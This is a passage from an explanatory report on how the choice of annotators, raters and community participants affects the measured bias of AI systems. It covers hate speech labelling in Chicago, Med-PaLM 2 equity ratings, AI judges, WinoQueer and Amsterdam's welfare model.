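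The organisers combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most…". During training, a second model used these principles to pick the better of two answers, and the chatbot learned from those choices. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles its staff had written, keeping the rest of the process the same.

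Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of BBQ, a set of questions that a model can get wrong by relying on stereotypes. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well at maths and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. Anthropic called the reduction in bias "clear but small". It suggested that the result for disability may reflect the public's greater emphasis on accessibility, which led to a principle about understanding and adapting to people with disabilities.

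This is better evidence for including such a principle than for asking the public to write it, since a staff member could have added the same sentence. The comparison also used one model for each set of principles, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

The participants were a sample of the general public, not of the people a chatbot affects most. The organisers matched them to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not allow. Even a representative sample of 1,002 people would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

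The organisers also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trial runs without this filter, many participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. But the filter excluded anyone who knew little about AI, such as a tenant who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote her landlord's letters.

Anthropic had considered recruiting through organisations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. That might have brought in more people from some disadvantaged groups, but mainly those with careers in AI.

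## Who labels the training data

The Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles set general rules for a chatbot, whereas annotators influence a model one example at a time, for instance by marking one post as threatening and the next as harmless. The model learns to reproduce their labels, and developers usually test it on more examples that the same annotators labelled. Its reported accuracy is therefore the rate at which it agrees with the annotators. If they all misread a certain kind of post, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

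### Five annotators and one post

Suppose a company is building a filter for threatening posts, and five annotators review a photo of a young man making a hand sign. Three think he is greeting a friend. The other two grew up nearby and recognise an insult to a rival gang. The company can turn their answers into a label in several ways.

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless |
| Threatening if anyone says so | Threatening |
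| Threatening only if everyone says so | Harmless |
| Keep the proportion | 40% threatening |

When annotators disagree on a label, dataset creators commonly go with the majority. Among the hate speech datasets that *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed, creators used a simple majority for 48, brought in extra annotators for 27 and held meetings for eight.

A majority vote can remove a minority's reading almost completely. If one annotator in five would recognise the sign, and the company picks five at random for each post, the chance that at least three of them recognise it is

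10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

About 942 out of 1,000 such posts would be labelled "harmless". The test set would be mislabelled in the same way, so a model that recognised the sign every time would score about 6% on these posts. Labelling a post threatening if any annotator calls it that would catch about two-thirds of them, but one careless annotator could then get any post labelled threatening.

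According to *Web(er) of Hate*, a single label is acceptable when annotators are meant to apply one fixed definition, but counterproductive when the aim is to record how their judgements differ.

### What two local people recognised

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared local people with trained outsiders as labellers. The researchers wanted to build software that would help prevent gang violence in Chicago. Four people labelled 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young people with apparent gang ties, for aggression, loss (such as grief over a death or an imprisonment) and substance use.

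Two of the annotators were African American Chicagoans, a man in his early twenties and a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for a violence prevention organisation. Her job gave her domain expertise as well as local experience. The other two were social-work students, one African American and one white. The students' training included 100 practice posts and a week of reading local Twitter accounts. The researchers gave the locals no training in how to define the three labels, because they wanted to learn how the locals themselves defined them.

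The table shows how closely the labels matched, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two locals | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Locals and students | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The students marked only 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets as aggressive, while the locals marked 13.4% and 20.3%. As a result, the students gave conflicting labels to only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the locals. But the students agreed less about which tweets were aggressive. These percentages imply that both students marked only about 15% of the tweets that either of them considered aggressive, compared with about 43% for the locals.

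Interviews with the locals explained many of the differences. The locals recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and a drawing of several faces as a set of local rappers who had been killed. They also knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance, while "throwing down" the sign shows contempt.

Locals and students disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 tweets that contained hand gestures, compared with 19% of all tweets. The students were no more likely to disagree with each other about these tweets, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

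Local annotators sometimes judged a tweet less harshly than students did. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018), which used the same tweets, reports that students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful while locals thought it neutral. When the two groups disagreed about whether to label a photo showing a joint as substance use, the students had nearly always applied the label.

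With only two people in each group, personal habits could account for much of the difference. The students may have agreed more about loss because they had trained together, while each local had to decide what counted as loss. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels were accurate, since two students who had learned the same mistaken rule would still agree.

Some of the gap in aggression labels may reflect priorities rather than knowledge. Patton and colleagues suggest that the locals marked more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could kill someone they knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing a stereotype. The interviews covered about a tenth of the disagreements, and the locals admitted they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

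### Whether local knowledge improved the classifier

The same research group at Columbia University had already used local knowledge to train student annotators. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the group hired two young men who had left Chicago gangs. The men explained that a clapping-hands emoji could refer to a shooting, and that one apparent denial of a killing was a line from a rap song.

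At first the two men left out much of what they knew about gangs, because they did not think of it as expertise and could not tell what outsiders were missing. Labelling tweets alongside people who knew nothing about gangs helped them see what they needed to explain. A student later used their explanations to interpret a tweet that neither man had seen, which suggests that some local knowledge can be taught.

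Frey and colleagues also built a tool that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, drawing on the men's interpretations. It was 89.8% accurate on the group's tweets, compared with 81.5% for a standard Twitter tool. But the new tool was designed for these tweets, so the comparison does not show how much the men contributed.

In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large collection of tweets. They measured its performance with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed posts and false alarms. The classifier scored 67.2 using about a million tweets from the young people's own social network, compared with 63.0 using general Twitter data, 62.5 using tweets from the South Side of Chicago and 61.2 using tweets in African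 American English. Matching the young people's dialect or neighbourhood was therefore not enough to equal the score from their own network. Local youths explained slang and helped settle disputed labels, but the researchers did not train a version without their help.

In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that this classifier often relied on words such as "a" and "on" when it classified a tweet as aggressive. They asked domain experts to highlight the words that made each tweet aggressive, then trained a new model to focus on those words.

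| | Same type of model without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| F-score | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Most influential word was one the experts had highlighted | 50% | 69% |
| Tweets that became "aggressive" after adding "on" (out of 800) | 40 | 23 |

The experts' knowledge improved the reasons behind the model's outputs much more than it improved the model's score. This matters because a false alarm could bring a young Black or Latino man under suspicion.

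The experts also disputed 39 of the 329 aggression labels. The original annotators had agreed almost perfectly on aggression, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A team that checked only for agreement would have had no reason to recheck these labels.

None of these comparisons tests local labels against outsiders' labels. Blandfort and colleagues had both kinds for the same tweets but combined them, treating a tweet as aggressive if any annotator said so. This gave them 457 aggressive tweets, compared with 185 under a majority vote. They preferred to flag too many tweets rather than too few because social workers would check the results. The same rule would be dangerous if police used the classifier to pick suspects. Frey and colleagues chose to share their data and methods with community organisations instead of the police.

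If the researchers trained a separate model on each group's labels, each model would probably do best on a test labelled by the same group. The researchers would still need an independent way to decide which group was right.

### Activists and the crowd

The widely repeated claim that expert labels produce better models has this weakness. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets, then had paid crowdsourcing workers label the same tweets. The workers, by majority vote, labeled 5.8% of the tweets racist and 19.0% sexist, compared with 1.4% and 13.1% for the activists. The activists, who had more relevant knowledge, saw less hate speech than the workers, whereas in Chicago the people with more relevant knowledge saw more aggression than the others.

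With the best combination of inputs, Waseem's model scored 91.2 when trained on the activists' labels and 83.9 when trained on the crowd's. But Waseem tested each model on labels from the same group that supplied its training labels, and the activists' labels may have been easier to predict. Even a basic comparison model scored 77.8 on theirs and 70.8 on the crowd's. On a separate dataset, Waseem's best system scored 70.05 at telling hate speech from other tweets, against 69.94 for an earlier system, and did much worse at separating racism from sexism.

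The activists agreed only weakly with the crowd's majority vote (kappa 0.34) but much more closely with its unanimous labels (0.70). Waseem therefore suggests using experts mainly for tweets that divide the crowd. This would save money and spare activists from reading so much abuse, but it would miss anything that the whole crowd misunderstands, like the hand signs in Chicago. Patton and colleagues handle such cases better, with a model trained to predict when students and locals would disagree. Using images alone, it did far better than chance after only 50 tweets. A team could use a similar model to choose which posts to show local people.

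Who counts as an expert also matters. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* found that experts or trained workers had labelled 28 of 63 datasets, but "expert" could mean an undergraduate with a little training, a software specialist or a member of the group targeted by the abuse. Díaz and Smith found the same vagueness in machine learning papers more generally.

### Labelling anti-autistic language

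In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators reach agreement. An autistic researcher led the project, and four of its six annotators were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and several other conditions. All six received training on autism, then labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit over several rounds. After each round, they discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and the researchers revised the labels.

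Agreement among the annotators was worse than chance in the first round (−0.3), rose to 0.2 in the second, and eventually became moderate. At first they had to distinguish implicit from explicit prejudice, and later they also had to distinguish hostility to autistic people from hostility to disabled people in general. They came to prefer a simple choice between "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic".

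Much of the early disagreement therefore came from the categories and missing context. People with relevant experience can still disagree if they can't tell from a sentence whether its author is autistic or joking. The annotators had also gained practice and heard each other's reasons, so the simpler labels may not be the only reason agreement improved.

Discussion can also remove minority views. Working alone, half the annotators had called certain sentences prejudiced against disabled people but not specifically anti-autistic. In the group exercise, they labelled all of these sentences "explicitly anti-autistic". They also felt less confident about calling a sentence harmless when others were present. Some may have learned from the discussion, while others may have gone along with the group despite disagreeing.

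Including affected people among the annotators does not guarantee them much influence over the labels. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of anti-autistic language, had nine volunteer annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes giving each segment of such a dataset to three randomly chosen annotators. If exactly three of nine annotators were neurodivergent, they would be outnumbered on a given segment 77% of the time, and a majority vote could overrule them. *AUTALIC* keeps the annotators' identities private, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking whether neurodivergent annotators chose different labels.

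### Telling annotators about dialect

The Chicago study could not separate the effects of annotators' identity and knowledge. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) came closer in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by changing only the information annotators received.

Researchers found that annotators of two widely used collections of tweets had more often labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive, and that classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in a dialect more typical of white Americans. If not being flagged is the favourable decision, this is a large breach of equal opportunity. Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94% against 88%), because accuracy measured only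 how well it matched the annotators' labels.

For the experiment, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged the third to consider the author's likely race. A "no" counted as 0, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "yes" as 1. These are the averages for tweets in African American English.

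| | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Does it offend you? | 0.33 | No significant change | 0.25 |

Three-quarters of the workers said they were white, so a company could apparently change its labels without changing whom it hires. This supports the objection that affected people can share what they know without having to do all the work themselves. But giving annotators the name of a dialect is a crude substitute for understanding it, because they would not learn from the name that "clapped" can mean "shot", for example.

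Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Some of the tweets may have been offensive in any dialect, and workers who had just read about race may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not check the new ratings against the judgments of African American English speakers. They also did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on a model's fairness is unknown.

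### How far demographics predict labels

Recent studies suggest that annotators' identity usually explains little of how they label, so recruiting a balanced set of annotators may not fix many problems. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of labelling sexist tweets, attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets and the remaining 8% to demographics and random error. Whether an annotator was a man or a woman made no significant difference.

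*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports a similar result for posts about US elections. Most links between annotators' demographics and their labels were weak. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the strongest was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation. For hate speech, the link with ideology was 0.17.

These averages can hide large differences over a few posts. Suppose two equally large groups label 1,000 posts. They agree on 980, half of which they call offensive, but split completely over 20 that contain a slur one group has reclaimed. Group membership then explains only 2% of the variation in labels, but it accounts for every disagreement. A filter trained only on labels from the group that hasn't reclaimed the slur would delete those 20 posts. Ethnicity also had a significant effect in the study of sexist tweets, where annotators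 from Africa were much less likely than others to call a tweet sexist.

Even where groups differ, one member cannot speak for the rest. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, criticises studies that only compare a community with outsiders, because those studies treat its members as if they all thought alike.

Annotators' attitudes may matter more than the characteristics companies usually try to balance. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of 109 people labelling sexist tweets, annotators' politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how closely their labels matched those of experts. A group with equal numbers of men and women could still include very few people who take sexism seriously.

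Most of this research also tests the effect of annotators' identity rather than their lived experience, because researchers can only analyse what a dataset records. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, reported no annotator demographics. Across all the surveyed datasets, 33 recorded gender, but only seven recorded annotators' previous experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. A weak link between gender and labels is therefore little evidence about whether someone who has been stalked reads a threatening message differently.

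### Modelling each annotator

Developers can build a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately, instead of combining the labels before training. Typically, all annotators share the part of the model that processes the text, and a small additional part learns how each person labels. For the photo of the hand sign, this kind of model could predict three answers of "harmless" and two of "threatening". A moderator who saw that the two "threatening" predictions were for local annotators could ask one of them to look at the photo.

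This only works if annotators are fairly consistent. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One chose "neutral" most often, while another found the most contradictions. But an annotator who marks many posts as threatening may understand local gestures or may just be nervous, and a model would reproduce the pattern in either case.

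Separate predictions also require enough labels from each person. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which uses annotators' demographics to model their views, excluded anyone who had labelled fewer than 20 texts. Rules like this favour regular crowdworkers over an outreach worker who only has time to label ten. Demographics could help a model predict the views of people who have labelled little or nothing, but other studies have found only weak links between demographics and labels, which suggests that these predictions would often be poor for individuals.

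A dataset can keep every annotator's answer instead of settling disagreements by vote, but a filter trained on it must still delete each post or leave it up. Someone therefore has to decide how many predicted objections are enough to delete a post and whether a local person's objection should count for more.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which annotators have an automated conversation that draws out their relevant lived experience before they start labelling. They also receive a written product of the conversation to keep. With a matched control group, researchers can test whether reflecting on experience changes people's labels. To find out whether the new labels are better, they would still need a standard that did not come from the same annotators.

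## Who judges a model's outputs for bias

After training a model, a team can ask people to judge its outputs. These raters see finished answers, so they may notice faults that nobody anticipated when choosing the labels. But as with labels, the team often has no independent way to settle disagreements between groups.

### Ways to check a finished model

Suppose a hospital wants to test a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Raters could assess each answer against a rubric, a written list of things to look for, such as stereotypes. They could also compare two answers to the same question and pick the more biased one, which is often easier but can't show that both answers are bad. The hospital could use adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people write questions likely to provoke a bad answer. It could also write a fixed set of test questions and reuse them on every new version.

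The people who write the questions limit what the raters can find. If nobody asks the chatbot about being pregnant while using a wheelchair, even a rater who has had that experience won't see how it answers.

In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) used all these methods to test Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for medical questions. Their collection of adversarial questions, EquityMedQA, contains 4,619 examples. People wrote some of them, including questions with prejudiced premises and questions about tropical diseases. Med-PaLM 2 generated most of the rest, as variations on questions it had already answered badly.

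Their rubric lists six kinds of bias:

- being inaccurate for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- using stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of unequal health
- accepting a prejudiced premise
- withholding information or opportunities from some groups

Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable advised on the rubric, and the researchers added the item about premises after seeing Med-PaLM 2 accept the premises of prejudiced questions. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2023) had covered bias more briefly, as part of a broader assessment of answer quality in which one clinician rated each answer. The longer rubric led raters to report considerably more bias than an earlier evaluation of Med-PaLM 2 had found. It gave them specific faults to look for, but because it covered only bias, some raters may have used it to report answers that were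 poor but not biased.

Another rubric covered pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as the patient's race. Raters first decided whether the ideal answers should differ. A white woman and a Black man who ask about their risk of breast cancer need partly different advice, so identical answers could be a fault. Health equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ. They reported bias in 18.3% of the handwritten pairs, compared with 12.7% for physicians, though the margins of error overlap.

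### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

The preprint *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes a study that collected 17,099 ratings from 282 people. The 9 health equity experts worked in fields such as social work and public health, and five of them also had medical training. The 262 consumers had no professional training in health equity or medicine. They rated answers to only one set of 240 ordinary and adversarial questions, while the experts rated answers from every set. The preprint gives the consumers' results in detail.

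| | Physicians | Health equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Mixed set: ratings that reported bias | 7.8% | 22.0% | 42.9% |
| Mixed set: answers that a majority called biased | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial sets: ratings that reported bias | 14.1% | 12.6% | Not asked |
| Agreement within the group (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

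Equity experts reported nearly three times as much bias as physicians on the mixed set, but slightly less on the adversarial sets. This may be partly because physicians' earlier ratings shaped the adversarial sets. The researchers picked 121 earlier questions because at least one physician had called the answer biased, and Med-PaLM 2 generated variations of them. These variations made up more than two-fifths of the adversarial questions in the comparison, and physicians reported more bias on them than equity experts did. On a set about inequality in American healthcare, equity experts reported more inaccuracy and more exclusion than physicians did. Each profession may be best at finding the kinds of problem it already knows how to recognise.

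This study is the most direct comparison of professional and non-professional raters in medicine discussed here, but it only partly tests lived experience. Physicians and equity experts both have domain expertise, though in different subjects. The researchers wanted consumers to draw on their lived experience, but recruited them to resemble the US population in age, race and ethnicity, so the group could include people who had rarely seen a doctor.

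Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported the most bias, in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 and over. Older people have usually had more contact with doctors, so if experience of healthcare were the main reason for noticing bias, they would probably have reported more of it. Younger people may have a broader idea of what counts as bias. Black participants reported bias more often than white participants (59% against 37%), while men and women did not differ significantly.

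Effort may also have mattered. Physicians rated a median of 344 items each and spent about a minute on each. Consumers rated only three answers and spent a median of 13 minutes in total. Consumers may have found more because they looked for longer, or physicians may have needed less time because they knew the subject.

### Reports and detection

These percentages don't measure how well each group detects bias, because the study had no independent record of which answers were biased (a "ground truth"). Two invented cases show why this matters. In both, physicians flag 78 of 1,000 answers and equity experts flag 220, close to the rates on the mixed set.

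| | Biased answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| If 200 answers are biased: physicians | 48 | 30 |
| If 200 answers are biased: equity experts | 100 | 120 |
| If 50 answers are biased: physicians | 25 | 53 |
| If 50 answers are biased: equity experts | 25 | 195 |

The hospital would see the same number of flagged answers from each group whether 200 answers were biased or only 50. If 200 are biased, the equity experts catch twice as many of them as the physicians do. If 50 are biased, both groups catch the same number, but the equity experts raise almost four times as many false alarms.

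People who respond to a real fault should tend to flag the same answers, so agreement between raters is some evidence that a fault is real. On the mixed set, the agreement scores imply that when one physician had flagged an answer, another would flag it about 16% of the time, compared with 8% for any answer. The figures are about 31% and 22% for equity experts, and 44% and 43% for consumers, so one consumer's objection was almost no help in predicting whether another would object. All three groups' agreement scores are far below 0.67, the minimum that *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), which used AI models as raters, set for treating a result as more than exploratory.

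Low agreement doesn't prove that the raters were careless. An answer about childbirth might offend one patient for a good reason that another has never had to consider. But a hospital that used one rater per answer, as most of the adversarial sets did, would get very different results depending on the rater.

In a few cases, the researchers knew what a rater should have caught. They used nine questions about false racial beliefs in medicine that four physicians had written for another study. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. Five physicians and five equity experts saw that answer, and only one from each group flagged it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney equations over the newer ones without the adjustment. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their procedure may miss more bias than they would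 like. Nine questions are too few to show whether physicians or equity experts are better at detecting bias.

Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Newer studies suggest that reviewing answers one at a time may miss some biases. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten later models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and warn that a model can pass explicit tests of social bias while retaining hidden associations between groups and traits. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* found that the themes of a model's nursing care plans, and experts' ratings of their clinical quality, varied with patients' social and demographic details. A nurse who read one plan might find nothing wrong with it, because the bias appears only when someone compares plans for different patients.

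### AI models as raters

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly have one AI model judge another's answers. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. The questions came from community health workers in Rwanda, and the answers came from five AI models and other local clinicians. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including demographic bias.

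Human evaluation cost about $9.17 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive AI judge. But the AI judge closest to the clinicians, Claude Opus 4.1, matched their scores on only four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was generally harsher than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally more lenient.

None of the AI judges matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The judges found no such bias in about 3,000 answers, while the clinicians found some. Williams and colleagues also combined the AI judges into "juries", which matched the clinicians on at most five criteria and never on demographic bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites another study, in which two AI judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

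The clinicians' scores are not ground truth either. The clinicians tended to favour answers written by other clinicians, and they discussed their scores until these were within a point of each other, which may have removed some minority views. All six were general practitioners from one hospital, and no patients or community health workers rated the answers. Still, developers who used only these AI judges would have concluded that the answers contained no demographic bias, even though local doctors disagreed. The AI judges were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

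### Disabled people, other people and AI

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four AI models to rate comments from 1 to 10 for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. They collected 175 ableist comments and 25 that were not ableist, which could reveal whether raters saw ableism in harmless comments.

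| Rater | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Disabled people scored the ableist comments higher than non-disabled people did, but the two groups scored the other comments almost identically, so the disabled raters were not just harsher in general. The EquityMedQA figures cannot show whether the same is true of equity experts or consumers.

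However, the standard was not wholly independent. The researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist, so other disabled people were likely to agree. They also had only 25 comments to test for false alarms.

GPT-4 separated the two kinds of comment slightly better than disabled people did, even though the researchers gave only the human raters a definition of ableism. But the models still made mistakes. Disabled people gave an average ableism score of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while Claude gave it 6.6. A social media filter based on Claude's scores might therefore delete a post that was defending disabled people.

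The models also underrated the toxicity of insults that sound like praise. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.67 out of 10, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Three ordinary toxicity filters did worse, averaging no more than about 4 on the ableist comments, compared with 7.07 for disabled people.

Disabled people also gave better reasons than the models. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light. Claude said only that the comment misunderstood disability, while a disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight. A development team could turn that fact into a new test question but could do little with Claude's explanation. The models tested were older ones, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

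### Tests written by a community

Affected people can also help write the test. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner, Jang and colleagues asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person, and the other applies it to someone who is straight or cisgender (not transgender). A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

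Some earlier tests treated being queer as a single yes-or-no characteristic, and others assumed that every LGBTQ+ group faces the same stereotypes. Neither kind could measure prejudice aimed specifically at, say, bisexual people. On WinoQueer, 20 models averaged 66.5 overall, but 75.9 on sentences about asexual people and 60.0 on those that used the word "queer". Felkner and colleagues did not run an older test on the same models, so they do not show how many faults one would have missed in practice.

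They then retrained 16 of the models on either about 119,000 news articles on LGBTQ+ issues or 4.3 million tweets on similar subjects.

| | Original models | Retrained on news | Retrained on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (ideal is 50) | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models that scored below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The average after retraining on tweets is close to the ideal score of 50 only because half the models overshot and now applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. One version of GPT-2 went from 55.8 to 38.7, further from 50 than it started. Measured by distance from 50, retraining on tweets still worked better than retraining on news, but by less than a comparison of the averages would suggest. Retraining also helped less with stereotypes about smaller groups, including nonbinary and asexual people.

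*Towards WinoQueer* (2022), the forerunner of this test, predicted that text by queer people about themselves would reduce bias more than news coverage of queer issues. The test's result fits that prediction but does not isolate the effect of lived experience. The researchers selected tweets by subject and hashtag, so they could not be sure who wrote them, and tweets differ from news in many other ways.

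The researchers used the survey answers only to build the test, not to retrain the models. They measured the improvement with that same test, which compares the probabilities of prewritten sentences, and did not check what the retrained models would write for a user. All the models were small by today's standards. The test covers a limited set of stereotypes, so a low score would not have shown that a model was free of prejudice. The survey drew mostly American respondents and underrepresented older people and Black, Hispanic and Native American people.

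Community members can also find errors in existing datasets. Tang and colleagues report that people who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips in a widely cited collection of stuttered speech. Labellers who do not stutter tended to rely on the sound of the stutter itself, while labellers who stutter also paid attention to breathing, tone and speed.

Affected people's approval can be misleading too. Tang and colleagues cite the deaf scholar De Meulder, who warns that many deaf people have spent their lives coping with poor interpreters. They may rate a bad computer-generated signer as acceptable because they see it as one more style they have to put up with. Tang and colleagues would therefore include linguists and translation or interpretation experts alongside deaf evaluators. Combining the two kinds of knowledge makes sense because linguists can identify grammatical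 errors that deaf users have learned to tolerate, and deaf users can say which errors stop them understanding.

### Audits by ordinary users

In a user-led audit, the people who use a system decide what to test and judge the results. One person might notice that a chatbot becomes patronising when she mentions her disability. Others could ask the same questions with and without mentioning a disability, and compare the answers. Users might also try situations that researchers would not think of. This could be especially useful for disability, since *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* notes that existing audits have seldom considered harm to disabled people.

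But each user sees only a few answers, and people who have had a bad one are more likely to report it. Suppose a chatbot is patronising in 20% of its answers to people who mention a disability and 10% of its answers to others. The users would need about 200 answers to each group, collected in the same way whether or not anything seemed wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. Borrowers would find it harder to audit the lender, because they usually can't resubmit the same loan application as someone of a different sex.

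An audit can also focus on users without letting them judge the answers. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) presents a user-centred method for studying bias in chatbots, but it used an AI judge to score how technical and helpful the answers were. Four of the researchers and one outside annotator checked 198 of the scores. The AI judge's ratings correlated only moderately with theirs, at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness (1 would be a perfect correlation). A user who wanted a full explanation but got a simplified one might have disagreed with both the AI judge and the researchers about how helpful it was.

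## What happened in deployed public services

Raters and auditors can test a model only on the cases they are given. Once a public agency starts using the model, different people apply, staff decide how far to trust each score, and a mistake can lead to someone being investigated. Amsterdam's welfare office, the child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the homelessness services in Los Angeles all drew on experts or affected people, though at different stages. Only Amsterdam and Allegheny County have results from live use.

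### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's decision about which applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

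Fraud investigators worked on the model with data scientists, so the team had domain expertise from the start. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. They left out gender, nationality and postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed and approved the project.

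In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit claimants, advocates and other representatives. They met the council twice more, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The council argued that using year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms, and that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city reduced the number of inputs, removed age and continued.

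The city and the journalists agree on most of these facts but describe the council's role differently. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, says citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development and credits the council with identifying inputs that could discriminate. Another page on the site mentions only the council's "valuable input". Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told the journalists that "everyone was against it", and the council stopped taking part after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

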